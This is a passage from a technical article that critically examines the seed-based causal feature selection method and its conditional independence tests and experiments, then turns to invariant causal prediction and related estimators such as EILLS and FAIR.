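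$G^2$ is proportional to the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing either the candidate or the seed helps predict the other once the outcome is known. In large samples, $G^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution if the candidate and the seed are independent given the outcome. Its degrees of freedom are the number of outcome categories times $(r_x-1)(r_c-1)$, where $r_x$ and $r_c$ are the numbers of categories of the candidate and the seed. When the ward is mistakenly used as the seed in the registry, $G^2$ is 235 for time of arrival and 0 for a weakened immune system. With two degrees of freedom, the p-values are about $10^{-51}$ and 1, so even overwhelming statistical evidence does not protect against a wrong seed.

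The $G^2$ test assumes no particular form of relationship, but it needs enough cases in each combination of categories. If each variable has ten categories, testing two variables conditional on a third involves 1,000 combinations and 810 degrees of freedom. Each test takes time proportional to the number of cases.

Cutting continuous variables into categories for the $G^2$ test can be harmful, because conditioning on a coarse outcome no longer blocks the path from the seed to the non-causal variables. Suppose an analyst splits $Y$ only at its mean in the running example. Within each half, the seed has a correlation of 0.28 with $N$ and −0.27 with $C_1$, so the unstable variable $N$ ranks slightly above the real cause $C_1$. With five equal groups, the average correlations are 0.11 and −0.43, which gives the right order, but a test on 700 cases would still usually find that $N$ depends on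 the seed. The outcome therefore needs the finest categories the sample allows.

One of the two tests Kuang and colleagues used, which they call BNCI, is a mutual-information test from the package bnlearn. They describe it as proportional to $G^2$ but do not say how they applied it to their continuous simulated data. For jointly normal variables, the conditional mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the partial correlation, so a version of the test that assumes normality would rank the variables in the same order as Fisher's test.

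Their other test, RCIT (the Randomized Conditional Independence Test), can detect non-linear dependence without categories. It approximates a kernel test, which relies on the fact that two variables are conditionally independent if no function of one remains correlated with any function of the other after both have been adjusted for the conditioning variable. Checking a rich set of functions exactly means working with matrices that have one row and one column per case, or four million entries for 2,000 cases. *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery* (2017) introduced RCIT as a faster alternative. In outline, applied to the seed test, it works like this:

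1. Transform the seed, the candidate and the outcome into a small number of waves with random frequencies.
2. Regress the waves of the seed and of the candidate on those of the outcome, and keep the residuals.
3. Add up the squared covariances between the two sets of residuals, and compare the total with its approximate distribution under independence.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of cases, but the user has to choose several settings. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) lists them for a close relative of RCIT: the number and smoothness of the waves for each of the three variables, and how strongly the regressions shrink their weights. Because the waves are random, two runs on the same data can give different p-values, so an analyst should check that the ranking holds across several runs.

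*Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that RCIT in the causal-learn package does not directly support discrete variables. The version of RCIT compared in the paper used 100 waves for the conditioning variable but only five for each of the others, which may be too few for a complicated relationship.

If the outcome has only a few possible values, the analyst can use a simpler test. This involves measuring the dependence between the candidate and the seed within each outcome group, then repeatedly shuffling the candidate's values within each group and measuring the dependence again. The shuffled results show how often chance produces a dependence as strong as the observed one. This is probably the best choice for a yes-or-no outcome, because it doesn't assume normality or rely on an approximation to the distribution under independence.

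### Why tests with a continuous outcome can fail

With a continuous outcome, no conditional independence test is reliable for every distribution. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5 per cent of the time for every continuous distribution, it also detects dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the true distribution, which is no better than rejecting at random 5 per cent of the time.

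Almost no two cases have exactly the same value of a continuous outcome, so a test has to treat cases with similar values as comparable. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong, using an example of two variables that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. They are independent given the third variable's exact value, but any realistic analysis would find them strongly dependent. Every useful test therefore assumes that the variables change fairly smoothly with the outcome.

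According to He and colleagues, kernel tests commonly fail because of regression errors. These tests, and others that compare residuals, first estimate how each variable depends on the conditioning variable. If both estimates miss the same part of that relationship, it remains in both sets of residuals, which are then correlated even though the variables are conditionally independent. In two simulated scenarios, He and colleagues found false positive rates of 21 and 10 per cent. The higher rate came from the scenario in which the same components of the conditioning variable mattered for both the regressions and the dependence.

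More data can make this worse unless the regressions also improve. Suppose the residuals of the seed and a non-causal variable each contain independent noise with variance 1, plus the same curved component, with variance 0.05, that the regressions missed. The residuals then have a correlation of 0.048. A test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly report dependence about a third of the time with 1,000 cases and almost always with 10,000. Estimating the regressions on a separate part of the data does not solve the problem, as He and colleagues stress, because errors from separate samples can still have similar shapes.

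In the seed test, the variables most closely related to the outcome are probably most at risk, because a poor regression can miss more of their relationship with it. These include the unstable variables that the method is supposed to remove. Plotting the residuals of the seed and of each highly ranked variable against the outcome would reveal such a bend.

He and colleagues also found that the power of kernel tests depends heavily on how locally they measure dependence. If the dependence changes sign along the conditioning variable, as in the example with $Y = C_0C_1 + e$, a test that averages over the whole range misses it. A test that is too local has too few cases at each point. Choosing the setting that gives the most power helps find real dependence, but it can also favour settings that detect regression errors. In one experiment, this raised the false positive rate with 200 training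 cases, but with 1,000 the rate stayed under control at every setting.

### How many cases the test needs

An analyst can estimate the necessary sample size before running the test. For Fisher's Z test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, it is

$$n \approx 4 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}|\rho|}\right)^2$$

where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the margin that puts 80 per cent of samples above it. With $m$ equally strong independent causes and noise of the same variance, the partial correlation is $-1/m$, so the required sample is roughly $8m^2$:

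| Number of causes | Partial correlation | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.50 | 30 |
| 6 | −0.17 | 280 |
| 12 | −0.08 | 1,130 |
| 24 | −0.04 | 4,500 |

Kuang and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 cases and up to 24 causes. With 24 equal causes and a linear outcome, any given cause would be detected in a sample of that size only 46 per cent of the time. The simulated causes had unequal effects that were not purely linear, so this figure is only a rough guide to how hard the task is. Kernel tests generally need more cases than Fisher's test when the relationships are linear and normal, because they also test for many other kinds of dependence.

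### How many variables to keep

In their prediction experiments on simulated data, Kuang and colleagues set $k$, the number of variables to keep, to the true number of causes, which an analyst with real data would not know. A smaller $k$ leaves out causes, and a larger one lets in non-causal variables, any of which may be selected because their p-values are random. Suppose there are six causes and 14 isolated non-causal variables, one of which is unstable. With $k = 8$, the unstable variable has a one in seven chance of entering the model even if the test ranks all six causes first.

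Cross-validation, the usual way to choose such a number, does not work here. It measures error on held-out data from the training environment, where unstable variables improve predictions. In the running example, adding $N$ halves this error, so cross-validation would choose $k = 3$, which gives a model that fails in other environments.

The alternative, which Soleymani and colleagues use, is to keep every variable with a p-value below a significance threshold, so that the number kept depends on the evidence. If the test is accurate, a threshold of 0.05 gives each isolated variable a 5 per cent chance of entering the model, regardless of how many causes there are. With 100 such variables, about five would enter. Most would be unrelated to the outcome and receive small weights, so they would do little harm, but one of the five could be unstable.

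A stricter threshold reduces this risk but also reduces power. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so 100 tests at an overall level of 5 per cent need a threshold of 0.0005. At that threshold, detecting one of six equal causes 80 per cent of the time takes about 660 cases instead of 280, and detecting one of 24 takes about 10,750 instead of 4,500. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the variables it keeps. Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong because of poor regressions or a coarse outcome.

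How strict the cut-off should be depends on which mistake would do more harm. Leaving out a cause raises the prediction error in every environment, whereas keeping an unstable variable raises it only where that variable's correlation with the outcome has changed. The increase there may be much larger, however. If the analyst expects the new environments to resemble the training data, a lenient cut-off is reasonable.

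A high p-value, however, is weak evidence that a variable is non-causal. With six equal causes and 100 cases, each cause has a 62 per cent chance of a p-value above 0.05 in Fisher's test. Weichwald and colleagues describe the same convention in brain research, where features count as "irrelevant" if there is too little evidence to reject independence.

A confidence interval for the partial correlation is more informative than the test result alone. Suppose a candidate has a sample partial correlation of −0.03 with the seed. With 100 cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.23 to 0.17, which includes the −0.17 expected from one of six equal causes. With 2,000 cases, it runs from −0.07 to 0.01, which excludes that value. The analyst can then sort candidates into three groups: those whose interval excludes zero, those whose interval contains only values too small to matter, and those that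 the data cannot classify. Subject knowledge is most useful for the last group.

### Repeating the test with a second seed

If the theorem's assumptions hold, any cause can serve as the seed and should give the same selection. An analyst can therefore rerun the test with an accepted variable as the seed and compare the two selections. In the running example, the seed $C_1$ has a partial correlation of −0.5 with $C_0$ and 0 with $N$, so the selection stays the same. The published algorithm does not include this check, but it requires only one more test per variable.

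The two rounds should be compared on the remaining variables, because the test between the two seeds is the same in both. If the analyst had started with $N$ as the seed and accepted $C_0$ by chance, the test with $C_0$ as the new seed would keep $C_1$, which was rejected in the first round. This disagreement would suggest that at least one seed is wrong or that two associations have cancelled out.

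Some disagreement is normal in small samples. If each round has 80 per cent power and the errors are independent, the two rounds will agree on a given cause only 68 per cent of the time. With a fixed $k$, the rounds can also agree on the wrong set. For example, if the noisy copy $L$ is among the predictors and $k = 2$, the rounds seeded with $C_0$ and $L$ both select $C_0$ and $L$ and leave out $C_1$. With enough data and a threshold instead of a fixed $k$, both rounds would keep $C_0$, $C_1$ and $L$.

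Agreement does not prove that the original seed was a cause. In the registry, the ward and time of arrival each select the other when used as the seed. Neither seed selects a weakened immune system, so the wrong selection passes the check. The data contain two groups of variables, with the variables in each group dependent on one another given the outcome, and these tests do not show which group contains the causes.

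An analyst can also check for a second group by using some of the rejected variables as seeds, or by testing every pair of predictors given the outcome, which takes 4,950 tests for 100 predictors. If a rejected variable depends on several other rejected variables, the analyst should look at both groups and judge which one plausibly affects the outcome. A hospital doctor would probably recognise that a weakened immune system can lead to sepsis, and that the ward and the hour of arrival more likely reflect how the registry collected its records.

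## How well the seed method did in its published experiments

Kuang and colleagues tested the seed method on simulated data in 2020 and 2022, and on two real datasets. In the simulations, no competing method had a lower average error or stability error. But much of this lead comes from how the researchers built the test environments, and with 80 variables the method did about as well as always guessing the mean outcome.

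### The simulated data

Each simulated dataset has 2,000 cases and 10, 20, 40 or 80 predictors. In the 2020 version, 30 per cent of the predictors are causes and the rest are non-causal. Predictors within each group are slightly correlated, but the two groups are independent, as the original theorem requires. With $m$ causes, the outcome is

$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (-1)^i\,\frac{m}{i}\,C_i + \sum_{j} e^{C_j C_{j+1} C_{j+2}} + \varepsilon$$

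where the second sum runs over every third cause. The strongest cause has $m$ times the weight of the weakest, and some causes also act together in a way that a linear model cannot represent.

The researchers then create environments by selection. One non-causal variable, $N$, is the unstable variable, and a case enters the data with probability

$$|r|^{-5\,|Y - \text{sign}(r)\,N|}$$

The number $r$ sets the direction and strength of the selection. At $r = 2$, a case always enters if $Y$ equals $N$, half the time if they differ by 0.2, and 3 per cent of the time if they differ by 1. This produces a strong positive correlation between $N$ and $Y$. A negative $r$ favours cases in which $Y$ is close to $-N$, which reverses the correlation. All models train at $r = 2$, and the ten test environments use $r$ values of ±1.3, ±1.5, ±1.7, ±2 and ±3.

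Every method except one ranks the predictors, and a linear model then uses the top $k$, where $k$ is the true number of causes. The seed method runs with each of its two independence tests, BNCI and RCIT, and takes its seed from an estimate of causal effects. Its seven competitors are:

- LASSO, random forests and mRMR, which favour predictors associated with the outcome;
- PC-simple, which uses conditional independence tests;
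- causal-effect ranking and global balancing, which reweight the cases to isolate each predictor's effect;
- invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same in several environments, and chooses its own number of variables.

### Results in 2020

The table shows the results Kuang and colleagues reported in 2020 for the seed method with BNCI and for two competitors. The third column converts the precision scores into numbers of causes.

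| Predictors ($k$) | Method | Causes in the top $k$ | Rank of $N$ | Average error | Stability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (3) | Seed method | 3 | 5 | 0.413 | 0.019 |
| | Causal-effect ranking | 3 | 4 | 0.413 | 0.019 |
| | LASSO | 2 | 3 | 0.994 | 0.506 |
| 20 (6) | Seed method | 6 | 14 | 0.644 | 0.049 |
| | Causal-effect ranking | 5 | 2 | 1.055 | 0.541 |
| | LASSO | 5 | 1 | 1.055 | 0.541 |
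| 40 (12) | Seed method | 12 | 16 | 0.879 | 0.111 |
| | Causal-effect ranking | 11 | 2 | 1.132 | 0.593 |
| | LASSO | 6 | 1 | 1.170 | 0.618 |
| 80 (24) | Seed method | 20 | 77 | 1.017 | 0.160 |
| | Causal-effect ranking | 19 | 3 | 1.168 | 0.613 |
| | LASSO | 3 | 1 | 1.177 | 0.619 |

The results depend mainly on whether $N$ ranks in the top $k$. With ten predictors, causal-effect ranking puts $N$ fourth, below the cut-off, so it keeps the same three causes as the seed method and has the same errors. With 20 predictors, it puts $N$ second and keeps it along with five causes. Global balancing and LASSO do the same, and all three methods have an average error of 1.055 and a stability error of 0.541.

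The 40-predictor results come close to isolating the effect of including $N$, the unstable variable. The seed method with RCIT selects 11 of the 12 causes and one harmless variable, and its errors are 0.909 and 0.121. Causal-effect ranking also selects 11 causes, but its twelfth variable is $N$, and its errors are higher, at 1.132 and 0.593.

With 80 predictors, global balancing had the lowest average error among the competitors, 1.167, and a stability error of 0.612. It found 14 of the 24 causes and causal-effect ranking found 19, but their errors were almost the same because both methods kept $N$.

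The choice of $k$ also favours the seed method. With 20 predictors, RCIT ranked $N$ seventh, after the six causes, so an analyst who kept seven variables would have included $N$.

These results probably come from one dataset for each number of predictors, because the ranks are whole numbers and every precision score is an exact multiple of $1/k$. Different datasets could easily have changed the tie at ten predictors and the near miss at 20.

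### What guessing the mean would have scored

Neither paper compares the methods with a constant prediction, but the selection rule makes it possible to work out how one would score. The calculations in this part are not in the papers. With many causes, $Y$ varies so widely before selection that its distribution is almost flat over the range of $N$. In the selected data, $Y$ is then $N$ (or $-N$, if $r$ is negative) plus noise with variance $2/(5\ln|r|)^2$. The variance of $N$ is 0.68. This gives the root mean square error of two simple predictions, $Y = N$ and $Y = 0$:

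| Strength of selection, $\lvert r\rvert$ | Predicting $N$, $r$ positive | Predicting $N$, $r$ negative | Predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 0.92 |
| 1.7 | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.79 | 1.08 |
| 1.3 | 1.08 | 1.97 | 1.36 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 1.77 | 1.04 |

Over all ten environments, predicting $N$ has an average error of 1.184 and a stability error of 0.626 (dividing by ten environments instead of nine). Kuang and colleagues reported the same scores in 2022 for LASSO with 80 predictors, so the calculation seems to describe their data well. With that many predictors, LASSO does little more than copy the unstable variable.

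In 2020, the seed method with 80 predictors had an average error of 1.017 and a stability error of 0.160. Always predicting zero, which is about the mean outcome in every environment, does almost as well, with errors of 1.04 and 0.17. The seed method's low stability error at that size is therefore weak evidence that it had learned a stable relationship.

Even picking 24 of the 80 predictors at random would have beaten all seven competitors. A random choice leaves out $N$ 70 per cent of the time, and a model without $N$ should do roughly as well as a constant, or better. The expected average error of a random choice is about 1.08, and its expected stability error is about 0.31.

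With fewer predictors, the seed method did learn something useful. With 20 predictors, its average error in 2020 was 0.644, whereas predicting a constant would give an average error of about 1.0.

The decline at larger sizes is not only the fault of the seed test. With 40 predictors in 2020, the test found all 12 causes, so 0.879 is also the score of a linear model that knows exactly which variables are causal. Selection keeps only cases in which $Y$ is close to $N$, which reduces the variance of $Y$ in training to about 0.85. Whatever the linear model misses keeps a variance of $\tau^2$, and if that part is independent of $Y$ in the selected data, the best linear prediction has a mean squared error of

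$$\frac{0.85\,\tau^2}{0.85 + \tau^2}$$

As $\tau^2$ grows, this error approaches 0.85, the error of a constant prediction. Adding causes increases $\tau^2$ because the number of exponential terms rises from one with ten predictors to eight with 80. Leaving out a cause also increases it, since even the weakest contributes a variance of 0.68. A non-linear model on the same variables might therefore have done considerably better.

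The average errors also depend on the choice of test environments, half of which reverse the correlation between $N$ and $Y$. Kuang and colleagues report that their method did worse than the competitors when $r$ was above 1.5, where the correlation resembled the one in training, and much better when $r$ was below −1.3. With 80 predictors, predicting $N$ would have had a lower average error than the seed method if fewer than about 36 per cent of the environments had reversed the correlation. These averages are therefore less relevant to an analyst who expects correlations to weaken but seldom to reverse.

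Every environment is a selected sample of the population. Without selection, $r$ would be 1 or −1. With 24 causes, the linear part of the outcome has a standard deviation of about 21 in the population, while the outcome in the training data has a standard deviation of 0.92, and selection keeps roughly one case in a hundred. The experiments therefore test transfer between narrow subsets of a population, not from a biased sample to the whole population.

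### Results over 50 datasets

The 2022 study repeats the simulation on 50 datasets for each number of predictors and averages the results. It also adds linked non-causal variables, to match the revised theorem. Thirty per cent of the predictors are causes, 30 per cent are linked, and 40 per cent, including $N$, are isolated. Each linked variable is an effect of two causes, which account for only about 7 per cent of its variance.

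| Predictors | Precision, seed method | Precision, best competitor | Errors, seed method | Errors, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.693 | 0.410 / 0.026 | 0.611 / 0.191 |
| 20 | 0.827 | 0.706 | 0.827 / 0.097 | 1.034 / 0.520 |
| 40 | 0.774 | 0.689 | 0.942 / 0.136 | 1.135 / 0.595 |
| 80 | 0.713 | 0.669 | 1.030 / 0.200 | 1.167 / 0.573 |

The seed method's results are for BNCI. Each pair of errors lists the average error first and the stability error second. RCIT did about as well, except with ten predictors, where its average error was 0.512.

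Kuang and colleagues count linked variables as correct choices, so precision here does not measure how well the method finds causes. They set $k$ to 60 per cent of the predictors for this measure, and a random selection would score 0.60. The seed method achieves 78 per cent of the possible improvement over that score with ten predictors, but only 28 per cent with 80. The scores also can't be compared with those from 2020, when only causes counted as correct and a random selection would have scored 0.30.

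For prediction, $k$ is again the number of causes. Linked variables can then take the place of causes, because the seed test keeps both. This may explain why the average error with 20 predictors rose from 0.644 in the 2020 study to 0.827. The paper doesn't report how many of the variables used for prediction were causes.

The average rank of $N$ is more direct evidence about screening. If the test ranked every cause and linked variable ahead of the isolated ones, and ordered the isolated ones at random, $N$ would have an average rank of 8.5 with ten predictors and 64.5 with 80. BNCI gave it average ranks of 8.34 and 53.48. Ranking all 80 predictors at random would give about 40, so the test still screened out $N$ at that size, but much less reliably. Such a loss of power is expected when each cause contributes only a small share of the outcome.

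Averaging over 50 datasets also shows that the tie at ten predictors in 2020 was partly due to chance. With causal-effect ranking, the average rank of $N$ was 3.48, close to the cut-off of 3, and the errors were 0.662 and 0.230. Both errors are about 43 per cent of the way from the seed method's to LASSO's, which would be expected if $N$ entered the model in roughly 43 per cent of the datasets.

With 80 predictors, the seed method had about the same average error as a constant and a slightly higher stability error (0.200 with BNCI and 0.247 with RCIT). The most likely reason is that $N$ still entered the model in some of the 50 datasets.

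### When linked variables also affect selection

Kuang and colleagues also tested cases where selection depends on linked variables, which the revised theorem does not allow. They used 20 predictors, ten of them linked. Between one and five of the linked variables also influenced which cases entered the data.

Every method's error rose as more linked variables affected selection. The seed method generally still had the lowest error, especially when the test environment reversed the correlation, but its margin shrank from more than 1 to less than 0.5. The plotted errors lie roughly between 0.5 and 2.5 when one linked variable affects selection and between 2 and 3.5 when five do.

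This suggests that the method gets worse gradually instead of failing as soon as an assumption is false. But the test covers only one kind of violation. It doesn't cover selection that depends on a cause, or hidden variables that affect both the outcome and a non-causal variable. At least one of these is likely in many medical datasets.

### Voice recordings and house prices

The Parkinson's dataset comes from a six-month trial of a device that let 42 patients record their voices at home, with about 200 recordings per patient. The task is to predict a clinician's score of each patient's motor symptoms from age, sex, time of the test and measurements of the voice. Kuang and colleagues split the patients, in the order they appear in the data, into one group of 21 and three groups of seven. They trained every model on the large group and tested it on all four.

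When the test data came from the same group as the training data, the correlation-based methods (LASSO, mRMR and random forests) did better than the seed method and global balancing, and so did ICP. In the other three groups, the causal methods did better, and the seed method with RCIT was usually the best or close to it. Its advantage was largest in the group whose average predictor values differed most from those in training. Using more of the selected variables sometimes made predictions in the new groups much worse.

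The results are as hoped, but the evidence is limited. Groups of seven patients can differ by chance, so three test groups are weak evidence about new patients in general. The ten repetitions of each experiment do not address this, because they redrew only the test data. Recordings from the same patient are also far from independent, and the training group's roughly 4,200 recordings come from only 21 patients. The papers mention no adjustment for this in the independence tests, so the p-values could be much too small.

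The voice is unlikely to cause the clinician's score, so the selected variables may not be causes. Neither paper names the seed for this dataset or lists the variables the method kept. The experiment shows that one ranking of variables transferred well between these groups, but not that it did so because the variables were causal.

The house price data, which Kuang and colleagues added in 2022, cover sales in King County, Washington, between May 2014 and May 2015. Each sale has 16 predictors, such as floor area and the number of bedrooms. The researchers divided the houses into six groups by year of construction, each spanning about two decades. They trained on houses built between 1960 and 1979 and tested on all six groups with the top six variables from each method.

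According to the paper, the seed method did best overall, and its lead was largest for houses built long before or after the training period. LASSO and causal-effect ranking did better when the training and test houses were similar. The errors on the plot range from about 400,000 to 750,000 dollars. The paper gives neither the spread of prices nor the error of a constant prediction, so it is hard to say whether any of the models was useful.

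The year of construction defines the environments and is also one of the predictors. A linear model that gives it any weight has to extrapolate from two decades to more than a century, so leaving it out could improve predictions for very old houses whether or not it affects the price. The theorem addresses false correlations created by selection on the outcome, but neither real dataset reproduces this problem, because the researchers divided the data by patient and by year of construction.

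### How fair the comparisons are

ICP was at a disadvantage in every experiment because the researchers gave it only one training environment. Its selection contained $N$ at all four sizes in both simulations. These results fairly represent what happens when an analyst has data from a single source, which is the problem the papers set out to solve. They don't show how ICP compares with the seed method when data from several hospitals are available. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) compared selection methods on 12 datasets under distribution shift and found that ICP did better than purely correlation-based methods but worse than the paper's own method.

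Global balancing may have been at a disadvantage too. Kuang and colleagues write that earlier balancing methods assumed either binary predictors or a linear model, but the simulated predictors are continuous and the outcome is not a linear function of them.

The simulations also contain only one unstable variable, among as many as 56 non-causal ones in 2020. A method can have a low stability error by leaving out that variable, even if it ranks all the others badly. With ten unstable variables among the 80 predictors, the method would have to exclude all ten, and a random selection of 24 would almost never do so. That test would be harder and probably more realistic, since a hospital's recording habits can affect many variables at once.

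The experiments also don't test the method as the theorem describes it, with a seed known from outside the data. In the 2020 simulations with 10, 20 and 40 predictors, the estimated seed must have been a real cause, because BNCI selected only causes. But the papers don't report how much better a known seed would have done across the 50 datasets in the 2022 experiments. Running each simulation with the strongest cause, the weakest cause and a non-causal variable as the seed would have shown how much the results depend on the choice of seed.

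### Evidence from other researchers

No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published. Later work on the same problem has mostly used other methods. *Causal Feature Selection in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2023), by Yang, Guo and colleagues, cites the 2022 paper but proposes a method that estimates causal effects with sample weights. *Federated Causally Invariant Feature Learning* (2025), by Guo, Yu and colleagues, extends the weighting approach to data that several organisations hold separately.

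Other researchers have found the same trade-off between familiar and shifted data without using a seed. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) simulates a health outcome that depends on smoking and nutrition. It also considers lung volume, a predictor that biases the estimated effects of the other two. Including lung volume made predictions slightly better when the test data had the same correlations as the training data, but worse when the correlations differed. This supports the general idea behind the seed method, but the researchers already knew which variable to remove.

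Evaluations of causal methods can suffer from selection bias. *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021) re-examined results on the Kemmeren dataset and concluded that selection bias was probably a key reason for the reported performance of several causal estimators. It recommends simulations as one way to avoid the problem. In the seed method's simulations, however, the researchers used selection to create both the training data and the test environments, so the scores depend partly on how often and how strongly they chose to reverse the correlation. A more convincing test would use data from hospitals or regions that differ for reasons outside the researchers' control, with a seed that experts agreed on beforehand.

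## Methods for cases where no seed is known

If no predictor is known to be a cause, the analyst needs other information to tell the causes from the spurious variables. Data from several environments or a known spurious variable can provide it. With a single dataset and no such knowledge, the separation depends entirely on assumptions about how the data arose.

### Several environments: invariant causal prediction

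An analyst with data from several hospitals can look for predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP):

1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty set, test whether the outcome given that subset has the same distribution in every environment.
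2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the predictors that appear in all the remaining subsets.

In a linear model, a subset passes if the regression weights and the spread of the residuals are the same everywhere. The running example, $Y = C_0 + C_1 + e$ and $N = sY + h$, has three predictors and therefore eight subsets. Suppose that $s$ is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. Every subset with $N$ fails because the weight on $N$ changes sign. The fate of the other four depends on what else differs between the environments:

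| Subset | Only $s$ changes | Mean of $C_0$ also changes | Means of $C_0$ and $C_1$ also change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| $\{C_0\}$ | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| $\{C_1\}$ | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| $\{C_0, C_1\}$ | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Any subset with $N$ | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **ICP's output** | Empty | $\{C_0\}$ | $\{C_0, C_1\}$ |

When only $s$ changes, the outcome has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes and the output is empty. When the mean of $C_0$ also changes, the average outcome changes too, so the empty set fails. $\{C_1\}$ also fails, because the change in $C_0$ appears in its residuals.

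If $S^*$ is the true set of causes, $\hat S$ the output and $\alpha$ the significance level of each test, Peters and colleagues guarantee that

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1-\alpha$$

ICP's output can contain a non-causal variable only if the test rejects the causal set $S^*$, because otherwise $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection. A test at the 5 per cent level rejects $S^*$ at most 5 per cent of the time, however many other subsets the analyst tests. Unlike the seed test, ICP does not require faithfulness, but it does require the outcome's mechanism to be the same in every training environment.

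The guarantee does not ensure that ICP finds any causes, because an empty output always satisfies it. Peters and colleagues show that with only one environment the output is empty by construction. They also prove that ICP can find every cause if, for example, each predictor has an environment in which an intervention shifts that predictor alone. Sometimes far fewer interventions are enough. If $C_0$ influenced $C_1$ in the running example, a shift in $C_1$ alone would rule out every subset that does not contain both causes.

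Peters and colleagues offer a fast version of the test that fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals between environments. With equal numbers of cases from $s = 1$ and $s = -1$, the pooled regression gives $N$ a weight of zero when only $s$ changes. The residuals then look alike in both environments, and the fast test wrongly passes subsets that contain $N$. But passing too many subsets can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it, so the guarantee still holds. The outputs in the table also stay the same.

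One dataset may also contain several usable environments. An analyst can split it by a variable that the outcome cannot influence, such as the year of admission. Splitting it by $N$ would invalidate the guarantee, because $N$ is an effect of the outcome.

Selection on the outcome is a bigger problem for ICP than for the seed test. If two registries leave out different shares of the patients without sepsis, the risk of sepsis given its causes will differ between them, and ICP will tend to reject even the correct subset. If it rejects every subset, the analyst at least has evidence that an assumption is false.

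ICP can sometimes use correlations instead of individual records, because the regression weights of standardised variables can be calculated from their correlations. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (Kabus, Kordtomeikel et al., 2026) applied ICP to correlations inferred from a language model's judgements about invented patients. The results describe the model's answers and may not hold for real patients. Hospitals that cannot share records could still exchange correlation matrices and run the same kind of test.

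The number of subsets doubles with each added predictor, from about a million with 20 predictors to more than $10^{30}$ with 100. Peters and colleagues suggest assuming a maximum number of causes. With at most five causes among 100 predictors, about 79 million subsets remain. First reducing the 100 predictors to 15 with LASSO would leave 4,944 subsets, but the guarantee would then also depend on LASSO keeping every cause.

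### Choosing the most predictive invariant set

ICP's intersection discards useful information when only $s$ changes. Of the four subsets that pass, $\{C_0, C_1\}$ predicts the outcome best, and choosing it would give the right answer. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, built an estimator, EILLS, on this principle. It chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

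$$\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)^2\bigr] \;+\; \gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq 0}\;\sum_{e}\Bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)X_j^e\bigr]\Bigr|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is zero only if the residuals are uncorrelated with every selected predictor in every environment, so the same weights are optimal everywhere. With a large enough $\gamma$, EILLS therefore picks the invariant set with the lowest error. Fan and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough.

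The required $\gamma$ depends on how much the environments differ. Suppose $s$ is 1 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other, so that the association with $N$ weakens but does not reverse. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives $N$ a weight of 0.43. By a calculation not in the paper, EILLS drops $N$ only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 13. Cross-validation within the training environments would favour a smaller $\gamma$, because including $N$ lowers the error in both.

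Unlike ICP, EILLS can also keep $N$ when the means of the causes differ between the training environments but $s$ does not. In that case $\{C_0, C_1, N\}$ is invariant and has an error of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the causes alone, so EILLS keeps $N$ and its predictions fail if $s$ changes later. ICP accepts both this set and $\{C_0, C_1\}$, but reports only their intersection, which excludes $N$. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) notes that, in general, a set containing all the causes and other variables can be invariant. Under certain conditions on the environments, the causes are the only minimal invariant set, meaning one that contains no smaller invariant set. These conditions do not hold when only $s$ changes, for instance, because the minimal invariant set is then empty.

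*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends EILLS to non-linear relationships. Its method, FAIR, trains a predictor together with one opposing function per environment. Each opposing function is trained to predict the predictor's errors from the variables the predictor uses. If it succeeds, the relationship is not the same in every environment, and FAIR penalises the predictor. The theory covers the optimal solution, which training may not reach.

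The search itself may be unavoidable in the worst case. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that merely deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard for linear models with two environments, even when every variance and covariance is known exactly. No algorithm can therefore do it in polynomial time for every input unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

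The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. It converts any such formula into a pair of covariance matrices that has a non-trivial invariant set exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to find invariant sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. Finding invariant sets remains hard even when the data uniquely identify the right set, and when every wrong set gives clearly different predictions in the two environments.

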